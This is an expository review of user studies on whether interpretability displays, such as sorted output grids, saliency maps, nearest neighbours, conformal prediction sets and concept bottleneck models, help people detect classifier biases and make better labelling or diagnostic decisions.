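People often discover biases just by looking at a system's outputs. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) give the example of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users noticed favoured white people over people of colour. The researchers therefore tested whether more elaborate explanations reveal more than a grid of images sorted by the network's score.

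They invented two animals, called Peeky and Stretchy, and generated pictures of them with a computer program. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs moves inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy, but in a narrow middle range of leg positions, either animal is equally likely. The program also controls the animal's colour, posture and position, the shape of its blocks, and the background.

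Sixt's team planted two biases in the training pictures. In the ambiguous middle range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the network information that the legs didn't. Block shape varied with the legs, with mostly cubic blocks on clear Peekies and mostly round ones on clear Stretchies, but it gave no extra help with ambiguous animals. Background and posture were unrelated to the label.

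A network doesn't necessarily use a bias in its training data. To test whether this one did, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute and compared the network's outputs.

| Attribute changed | Labels that changed | Median change in the logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
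| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The last column, R², shows how well a straight line predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute, where 1 is perfect. Making an animal redder usually pushed the logit towards "Stretchy", so colour has a high R². Changing the background moved the logit by nearly as much as changing the block shape, but the direction was unpredictable.

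The researchers counted legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. This choice depends on giving more weight to whether a feature moves the logit in a consistent direction than to how far it moves it. Bending the animal moved the logit slightly more than changing the shape of its blocks, so an engineer who cared about any unwanted change in the output might call posture relevant too.

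#### Three displays

The 240 participants in the main study each saw one of three displays. One of these, the sorted grid, arranged fifty pictures in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies. It was an output-level view because it used only the pictures and their logits.

The second display had the same layout but showed counterfactual images. The researchers used an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture. If $z$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the logit is

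$$f = w^\top z + b$$

Adding $\alpha w$ to the features changes it to

$$w^\top(z+\alpha w)+b = f+\alpha\,w^\top w$$

For example, if the squared weights sum to 4, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises the logit by 2. Running the network backwards from the new features produces a picture with the higher score. Each row of the display showed one animal at five levels of the logit, so a viewer could see which attributes changed.

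The third display showed concepts, which are recurring patterns of activity that an algorithm extracted from one of the network's internal layers. Each row showed five pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

Participants watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers excluded people whose written reasons were copied and pasted or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192 participants.

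| Display | People | All answers correct | Legs | Colour | Background | Block shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

The sorted grid did about as well overall as the counterfactual images, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.441). Counterfactual images were better for legs and colour, and the grid was better for the background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so these differences are weaker evidence than the overall result.

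#### What people saw and missed

The colour bias was hard to find in the grid because colour mattered mainly for ambiguous animals. Both colours were common among the clear Peekies and Stretchies in the outer columns. One participant concluded that colour was irrelevant because there were "blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Most people who expected a relevant attribute to match the label every time missed the bias, while some who thought in terms of likelihood found it. In an earlier study with 43 usable participants, only 48.8% identified colour as relevant from the grid.

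The high score for block shape may make the grid seem more informative than it is. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks in the data, so a network that used only the legs would also have produced a grid with cubes at one end and round blocks at the other. People who called shape relevant were right about this network, but the same reasoning could have misled them about a network that ignored shape, which Sixt and colleagues did not test.

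Counterfactual images avoid this problem when they change only what affects the score, but in practice they also changed the background slightly. The researchers measured this with a second network trained to read the attributes from a picture. Along a row of images, the average change on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.66 for the legs' position, 0.62 for block shape, 0.44 for colour and 0.045 for the background. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 thought it was too small to matter.

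People using the concept display did worse than guessing, which would give 50%. Most of them called the irrelevant attributes relevant (81.4% did so for the background), but only 32.2% called colour relevant. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. When it highlighted a whole animal, they could not tell whether the reason was its colour, shape or rotation.

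The grid's success depended on the researchers naming five attributes for participants to judge. An engineer who examines real photographs may have to think of the right attribute first. Sixt's team did not test saliency maps, so the study doesn't show whether a sorted grid is better than a heatmap.

### Judging defective models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted defects in classifiers and checked whether attribution methods revealed them. They then asked people to judge defective models.

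To create a shortcut, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.1. All the methods scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient reference, which used each method's own map of the background without an animal.

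These maps marked the background, but the comparison didn't include maps of a network that ignored the background. That control proved important in the later X-ray experiments with hospital tags.

The methods did worse with the other defects:

- **Wrong training labels.** The researchers switched the labels of 10% of the training images. For these images, the maps looked much the same as those of a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.
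- **Reset weights.** Guided backpropagation and several related methods barely responded when the researchers reset the network's upper layers, as in the randomisation tests.
- **Unfamiliar images.** For small pictures of clothing, networks trained on digits or on birds and dogs often produced maps that looked like those of a network trained on clothing. For most methods, however, the ranking of the pixels was almost unrelated, which a person would struggle to see.

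For the experiment with people, Adebayo's team trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten breeds of dog. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience of machine learning. The participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

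The experiment compared five cases: a normal model, one with its final layer reset, one trained on random labels, one trained with a different background for each breed, and a normal model tested on breeds absent from its training data. Participants firmly rejected the models with a reset layer or random labels, and they didn't recommend the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the model's wrong labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps.

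They rejected the shortcut model less firmly. The researchers tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds it had trained on, such as beagles in a canyon, where a shortcut tends to produce the right label. The table shows the average ratings.

| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated-gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

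With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the shortcut model well below the normal one. Most people who judged the shortcut model said the maps did not highlight what they expected, so some probably used the maps to spot the problem. With integrated gradients, however, the shortcut model got a slightly higher average rating than the normal one.

No group saw the labels without maps, so the experiment can't measure how much the maps added. The evidence that people relied on labels comes from the reasons they gave. Some may also have rated the shortcut model lower because the photographs looked odd, with every beagle in a canyon. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on labels because they already knew the breeds. People who couldn't recognise the breeds would have had more need of another clue.

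### Choosing a model and predicting its mistakes

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included a group that saw no maps. They recruited people with some machine-learning experience and gave them two tasks involving networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains.

In one task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. One network was trained on correct labels, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses or trains. Everyone first saw 32 examples with both networks' predictions and confidence. In the other task, participants predicted whether a network would change its answer after the researchers blurred a large rectangle in the image.

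Six groups saw maps, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the test questions. Some maps came from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, and others were artificial "oracle" maps that the researchers drew by simple rules. In the task of choosing between networks, anyone who understood the rules could always tell the answer from the differences between the two oracle maps.

| Maps shown | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
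|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No other group differed significantly from the group without maps after the researchers corrected for six comparisons. But the study had only 42 usable participants across seven groups, and most of the averages have a margin of error of about 10 points. A study this small could have missed a substantial effect of the maps.

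People chose the better network only 75.6% of the time, even though every question came with oracle maps that contained the answer. Participants interpreted these maps in very different ways, and nobody had told them the rules.

The written answers suggest that maps can also distract people from a pattern in the outputs. In the blur task, images the network had labelled as containing no bus or train kept that label after blurring. Five of the six people without maps (83%) mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Im and colleagues think that people who concentrated on individual maps may have missed simple patterns across the examples.

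### Estimating accuracy from maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can judge a classifier's accuracy from saliency maps. In the experiment, 166 people with computing-related degrees saw three photographs from each of twelve ImageNet categories, together with maps from one of three methods. They estimated the percentage of images in each category that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about six further images.

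| Maps | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about further images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME on both measures, and better than with guided backpropagation at estimating accuracy. But guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic measures of map quality, including the deletion test. People's trust and satisfaction were similar for all three kinds of map.

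Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study doesn't show whether heatmaps helped at all. An engineer who has labelled images can estimate accuracy directly by counting the network's correct answers. If the true accuracy for a category is 75%, an estimate from three random images is off by 21 points on average, and an estimate from fifty is off by about 5. The engineer therefore has little reason to estimate accuracy from a few heatmaps.

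### Why the tasks give different verdicts

Some of the disagreement comes from what people could see without maps. For wolves and huskies, Colin's baseline group saw five labelled images at a time, in no helpful order and without scores. Sixt's baseline group saw fifty images sorted by score, which made patterns much easier to notice. Grad-CAM did better than Colin's baseline, but this doesn't show that it would have done better than Sixt's sorted grid. In the experiment with dog breeds, people could identify most of the defects from the labels, so the maps could add little.

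Finding a bias also requires less knowledge than predicting an output. Suppose a network detects a horse when the evidence adds up to more than 3, with legs contributing 2, the body's outline 1.5 and grass 1. Someone who knows that all three matter can name every relevant feature. But if a horse stands on grass with its legs hidden, the total is 2.5 and the network misses it. To predict this, the person has to know roughly how much each feature contributes, which a heatmap of another horse doesn't show. The people who saw LRP maps named more parts of the animal but made only slightly better predictions, as we would expect.

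A heatmap can expose a background shortcut because the background occupies its own part of the picture. It can't show whether the network uses an animal's colour or the shape of its blocks, because both occupy the same pixels. A sorted grid can show differences in either, but attributes that go together in the data will also appear together in the grid.

People's prior knowledge can help or mislead them. Participants who were familiar with dogs could spot wrong breed labels without understanding the model. In contrast, because people could easily recognise cats and horses themselves, they expected the network to make fewer mistakes than it made. Participants had no prior expectations about Peekies and Stretchies, so those results are easier to interpret but less representative of checking a classifier for real photographs.

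None of these experiments compared a sorted grid with saliency maps for the same network. A fair comparison would need networks with known shortcuts, including some that ignore a feature that correlates with the label in the data. Otherwise, people could score well by calling every visible pattern a bias.

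## Experiments with people: catching errors and choosing labels

A doctor who consults a classifier wants the right diagnosis and may not need to know how the network works. To study this kind of use, researchers count how many decisions people get right with each display. A display can improve decisions without showing why the model gave its answer. For example, if a wolf classifier relies entirely on snow but has well-calibrated confidence scores, people can still use the scores to decide which labels to double-check.

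People with a display may do better than people without one but worse than the classifier alone. They may also accept wrong labels they would have rejected on their own, which researchers call overreliance. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what people answer without the classifier's help, or at least without the display.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online whether a ResNet-34's top label for a photograph was correct. About half judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, its confidence score, a short definition of the label and three typical training images. One group saw nothing else. Each of the others also saw one of the following:

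- **Grad-CAM:** a map for the top label.
- **Extremal perturbation:** a map made by searching for a small set of pixels that keeps the label's confidence as high as possible.
- **Salient-object map:** a map from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier.
- **Nearest neighbours:** the three training images with the predicted label that most resembled the new photograph, judged by the features in ResNet-34's last convolutional layer. Because it uses internal features, this is not an output-level view.

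| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object maps, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation than with confidence alone.

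The researchers chose 150 photographs that the network had classified correctly, 150 that it had misclassified, and 150 with adversarial perturbations that made it give a wrong label. The network's label was wrong for two thirds of the photographs, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, better than any group's average on the dog breeds.

### Unusual and ordinary mixes of photographs

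The researchers also chose a harder set of unaltered photographs than usual. They sorted photographs into six bins by the classifier's confidence and whether the label was right, then drew 50 from each bin.

| Difficulty | Confidence when the label was right | Confidence when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 or more | Below 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Hard | Below 0.3 | 0.8 or more |

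A rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 gets all the easy photographs right and all the hard ones wrong. In ordinary use, the bins differ greatly in size. About 71% of the dog photographs, for example, belong in the bin for correct, high-confidence labels.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how people would do on an ordinary mix. They left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the accuracy in each bin by how common that bin's photographs are. The weights can change the result a great deal. Someone who is right about 95% of the easy photographs with correct labels and 40% of the photographs in each other bin would average 49% if all six bins counted equally, but 79% if that first bin had a weight of 0.71.

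On the ordinary ImageNet mix, the confidence threshold alone reached 80.8%, people who saw confidence scores reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. People probably did better than the threshold here because they could recognise many of the objects themselves.

The extra gain from heatmaps is weak evidence that people learned about the classifier. People scored about 6 to 8 points above the threshold with all three kinds of heatmap, including the salient-object maps, which contain no information about ResNet-34. Heatmaps may help simply by drawing attention to the object. People shown salient-object maps also rejected labels more often, which helps whenever the network is wrong.

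On the ordinary mix of dog photographs, the threshold alone scored 81.1%. People who saw confidence scores, with or without heatmaps, did worse, scoring 76.5% in the comparison that Nguyen and colleagues highlight. Most of them were not dog experts and had little to add. Only the group shown nearest neighbours did better than the threshold, scoring 82.9%.

### When similar pictures help

Nearest neighbours work well when the predicted label is clearly wrong. In one case, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". The nearest lorikeets in the training set had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake. A Grad-CAM map would highlight the bird whether the label was right or wrong. Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels for partly hidden animals, because the training images showed the same kind of animal close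 up.

The same display misled people about adversarial pictures of dogs. The network's wrong label was often a breed that looked much like the right one, and three photographs of that breed made the label seem plausible. Heatmaps had a similar effect because they marked a broad area of the dog's body rather than a distinguishing feature. People caught the most mistakes in these pictures with the confidence score alone. The adversarial pictures help explain why nearest neighbours gave the best result on ordinary dog photographs but one of the worst in the full study.

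Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations tended to accept more of the network's labels, except for people shown salient-object maps. Accepting more labels raises people's accuracy when the classifier is usually right and lowers it when the classifier is usually wrong. The same explanation can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which photographs a study uses.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, none of whom saw confidence scores alone. The six who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. Because there were only 330 answers, the difference has a margin of error of about 10 points.

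The study also correlated people's accuracy with the usual measures of how well a heatmap overlaps the labelled object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in all other cases. A heatmap that outlines the object neatly may therefore not help people decide whether the label is right.

Shen and Huang instead asked people to guess the wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participants saw maps from Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation and SmoothGrad together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three methods. Maps are unlikely to help much with this task when both labels fit the same object, as "screwdriver" and "syringe" did.

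### Building a conformal set

People who reject a label still have to find the right one, so showing them several candidates may help. A top-three list always has three labels, even when the network's confidence in one of them is close to 100%, whereas a conformal set gets shorter as the network's confidence rises.

To build one, an engineer chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and collects $n$ labelled images that the network has not trained on. Each image gets a score of one minus the probability of its true label, so a high score means that the network did badly on it:

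$$s_i = 1 - p_{\text{true}}(x_i)$$

The engineer sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For a new image, the set contains every label $k$ for which $1 - p_k \le \hat{q}$.

For example, with 99 images and an error rate of 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.07. The set for the cello photograph then contains "cello" (0.839) and "acoustic guitar" (0.081), but not "banjo" (0.036). If a more ambiguous photograph's top four labels have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, its set includes all four.

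The error rate follows from how the scores rank. If the new image comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. There is therefore a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90 and the set contains the true label. This holds even if the network's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a poor network will usually produce longer sets.

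The 90% rate, called coverage, is an average, so it can be lower for some kinds of image. The guarantee no longer applies if the new images come from a different population. With a top-three list, the engineer cannot choose how often the list contains the true label and has to measure that rate afterwards.

### Conformal sets and top-three lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of list at nearly equal coverage. In the image task, people saw a photograph of a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose one of twenty labels. Of the three groups of 50 people, one had no help, one saw CLIP's top three labels, and one saw a conformal set. The lists didn't show confidence scores or which label CLIP ranked first, but people were told how often such lists contained the right answer.

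The table gives the size of each difference in accuracy relative to the typical spread between people.

| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Top three labels against no help | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Conformal set against no help | 0.8 | 0.00005 |
| Conformal set against top three labels | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The researchers found the same advantage for conformal sets in two text tasks. The sets for photographs were shorter than the top-three lists, with an average of 1.68 labels, and their length showed how uncertain CLIP was. They contained the right label 94.1% of the time and the lists 95.0% of the time, so their advantage didn't come from including it more often.

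*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* offers two simple models of a user that show why the length of a list of labels can matter. An expert verifier always recognises the right label if it is on the list, and a random guesser picks a label from the list at random. Suppose two displays each include the right label for 94 of 100 photographs. One always lists three labels. The other lists one label for 60 photographs, and that label is right for 57 of them. It lists three labels for the other 40 and includes the right one for 37.

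| User | Always three labels | One or three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verifier | 94% | 94% |
| Random guesser | 31% | 69% |

Real people fall between these extremes. In the photograph task, people without help were right more often than CLIP's top label (83.3%), so they had much less to gain than a random guesser would.

Another test by Cresswell and colleagues also suggests that set length matters. In one of the text tasks, they used the same model but lengthened the average set from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions on sets of the same length. Most of the loss came from having fewer single-label sets.

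In the photograph task, people given conformal sets chose a label from the set 95% of the time, close to the 94% coverage the researchers had told them to expect. People given top-three lists chose a label from the list 97% of the time, which suggests slight overreliance. CLIP was inaccurate on some objects, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, and seeing its sets tended to make people less accurate on these than the group without help.

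The experiment shows that a list of varying length can be better than a list of three labels without scores. It did not include a single top label or a list with confidence scores, such as the usual bar chart, whose bar heights also show uncertainty.

### Difficult photographs and long sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included confidence scores and used all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Each of the 600 participants saw one of four displays: no help, the network's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. Each person labelled sixteen photographs and could search the full list of labels.

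Twelve of the sixteen photographs had added severe blur, frost or snow. The researchers also balanced easy and hard photographs, and short and long sets. The table shows people's estimated accuracy for some of these combinations, with "clear" meaning photographs without added damage.

| Photographs | Average length of set | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
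| Clear, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Damaged, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The network's top label was right for all the easy photographs, so every other label in a conformal set was a distraction. For hard photographs, the top label was often wrong, and the set usually contained the right one. Longer sets helped less. On clear, hard photographs, people with conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8.0 labels, but only 52.8% of the time when they averaged 51.5.

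People most clearly relied too much on the predictions when judging hard, damaged photographs that produced long sets. The top-ten list contained the right label for only two of these ten photographs, and people who saw it were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% for people without help. Many could evidently have found the right label without the list. Conformal sets contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs, but people did no better with them than without help.

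Each combination of difficulty, damage and set length had only ten photographs, so some differences may come from the particular photographs. Without help, people did more than twice as well on the damaged photographs with longer sets as on those with shorter sets, which suggests that the network and people found different pictures difficult. The top-ten list also included scores, which the conformal set lacked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a varying length.

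Average accuracy over all the photographs was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the conformal set. Every display raised accuracy by at least 22 percentage points, but the displays differed from each other by at most 3. These averages depend on the unusually high share of damaged photographs, and a collection of mostly easy photographs would favour the top label.

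Zhang's and Cresswell's results are compatible. Cresswell's sets were usually shorter than the top-three list, because there were only twenty labels and CLIP was fairly accurate, while Zhang's sets could contain dozens of labels. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* warns against generalizing about the best coverage rate or algorithm from any single experiment.

### Who benefits from the sets

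An average gain in accuracy can hide a loss for some kinds of image or person. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran randomised experiments on three tasks and found that the gain from prediction sets differed between groups within the data. If sets raise accuracy by 10 points for one group and 3 for another, the disparate impact is 7 points.

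Giving every group the same coverage, a common proposal for fairness, made the inequality worse. If the network is less accurate on one group, the engineer has to add labels to that group's sets to raise their coverage, and can shorten the sets for the other group. People do better with shorter sets, so the group that already had the better predictions gains more. The researchers recommend making the average length of the sets equal across groups instead.

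A list with high coverage may still not look sensible to an expert. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared label sets from three conformal methods with the labels that several experts considered possible for each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class, but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

Another way to shorten a long list is to replace related labels with a broader one. In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), raters compared such lists with ordinary conformal sets for images. The raters preferred the ordinary sets when those sets were short, and the broader labels when the raters were unsure or the categories were very specific. Very broad labels such as "object" were generally unhelpful. The raters were the paper's authors, so this is weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

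### Diagnosing skin lesions

Medical studies test displays on people with relevant expertise. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people, mostly dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed pictures of pigmented skin lesions. They chose among seven diagnoses, first without help and then with one of four displays. Three displays used a ResNet-34 to show a probability for each diagnosis, the probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar pictures with known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

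The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the earlier raters' choices, presented in the same form, also helped. The malignancy score and the similar pictures made no measurable difference. A malignancy score of 84% may help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of cancer from another. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the form of support should fit the task.

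People took longer with the similar pictures, averaging 16.5 seconds a case compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they opened fewer of the pictures as the study went on. Nguyen's participants, by contrast, did well with similar pictures on ImageNet. Their task was easier because all three pictures had the predicted label, so they only had to judge whether the new photograph belonged with them. A doctor looking at similar lesions with several different diagnoses has to work out which resemblances matter.

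The lower-ranked diagnoses also affected people's decisions. When people disagreed with the network's top diagnosis, they usually kept their own only if the network had ranked it second or third. They were more likely to switch when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. People would not have seen these ranks and probabilities if they had been shown only the top label.

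To measure overreliance, the researchers changed some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median change in a person's accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the network's real output and a loss of 6.3% with the altered output. People at every level of experience were vulnerable. An altered list of probabilities looks just like a real one, so they could not detect the fault from the list.

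People with the least experience changed 26.0% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the network's output, and experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points when they had been unsure of their diagnosis, but nothing when they had been confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts should ignore the network when they are confident in their diagnosis.

The study also used Grad-CAM to improve teaching rather than to support individual diagnoses. For actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by long-term sun exposure, the maps marked more of the surrounding skin than for other lesions. The researchers suspected that the network was responding to sun damage around the lesion, and taught medical students to look for it. The students then diagnosed 47.3% of these lesions correctly, up from 32.5%.

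The improvement in the students' diagnoses shows that evidence in the background can be medically valid, so a map that marks the background doesn't always reveal a shortcut. But because it was the students who improved, the result doesn't show that the network itself uses sun damage.

### Separating the heatmap from the diagnosis

A study of doctors can show that a classifier helps them without showing which part of its display helped. In *Deep learning driven diagnosis of malignant soft tissue tumors*, six radiologists read ultrasound cases unaided, then read them again a month later with the network's predictions and heatmaps. Any improvement could come from the prediction, the heatmap or both. Separating their effects would require another group that saw only the prediction.

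*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* had a similar limitation. Six intensive-care doctors checked chest X-rays for air around the lungs, recorded an answer for each, and then looked at the same X-ray again with a heatmap. The marked area also shows the doctor that the software has detected something, so the heatmap works partly as a label. A second look might improve some answers even without the software.

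Studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, includes studies in which doctors saw the top three diagnoses and others in which they saw a probability. If doctors improve more in one study than another, the reason could be the display, the network's accuracy, the doctors' experience or the difficulty of the cases.

### Labels with concepts that people can correct

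Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included a group that saw only the label. A concept bottleneck model first detects named features, called concepts, and then calculates the label from these concepts alone. A list of the detected concepts therefore describes exactly what the model uses to calculate the label, which a heatmap of an ordinary network does not. However, the list doesn't show how the model detects each concept from the pixels.

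In the image experiment, 342 people labeled ten photographs of sparrows as one of two species. The model used six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". One group had no help, one saw the model's label, and one saw the label and the concepts. The last group could also switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. For example, if the model had missed a striped chest, a participant could correct this and get a new label.

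The model was right about eight of every ten photographs. The accuracy figures below are from the study, except for the first three in the last column, which are calculated from the other two columns and could be off by several points because of rounding.

| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
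| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but neither did significantly better than the group with only the label. People who always followed the model would have scored 80%, so the concepts added at most a few points to that.

In the last column, all three groups with help did worse on the model's mistakes than people who never saw its label, which suggests overreliance. But each person saw only two such mistakes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Seeing the concepts without being able to change them did not appear to protect people from wrong labels, but it did in a parallel experiment with fraudulent emails. When the model was wrong in that experiment, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label.

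About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label. The people who used the feature may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference in the email experiment.

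When participants made changes, they mostly made sensible ones. They changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. Their answers were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. The researchers had picked photographs in which all six features of the bird were clearly visible, which made the model's mistakes easier to spot.
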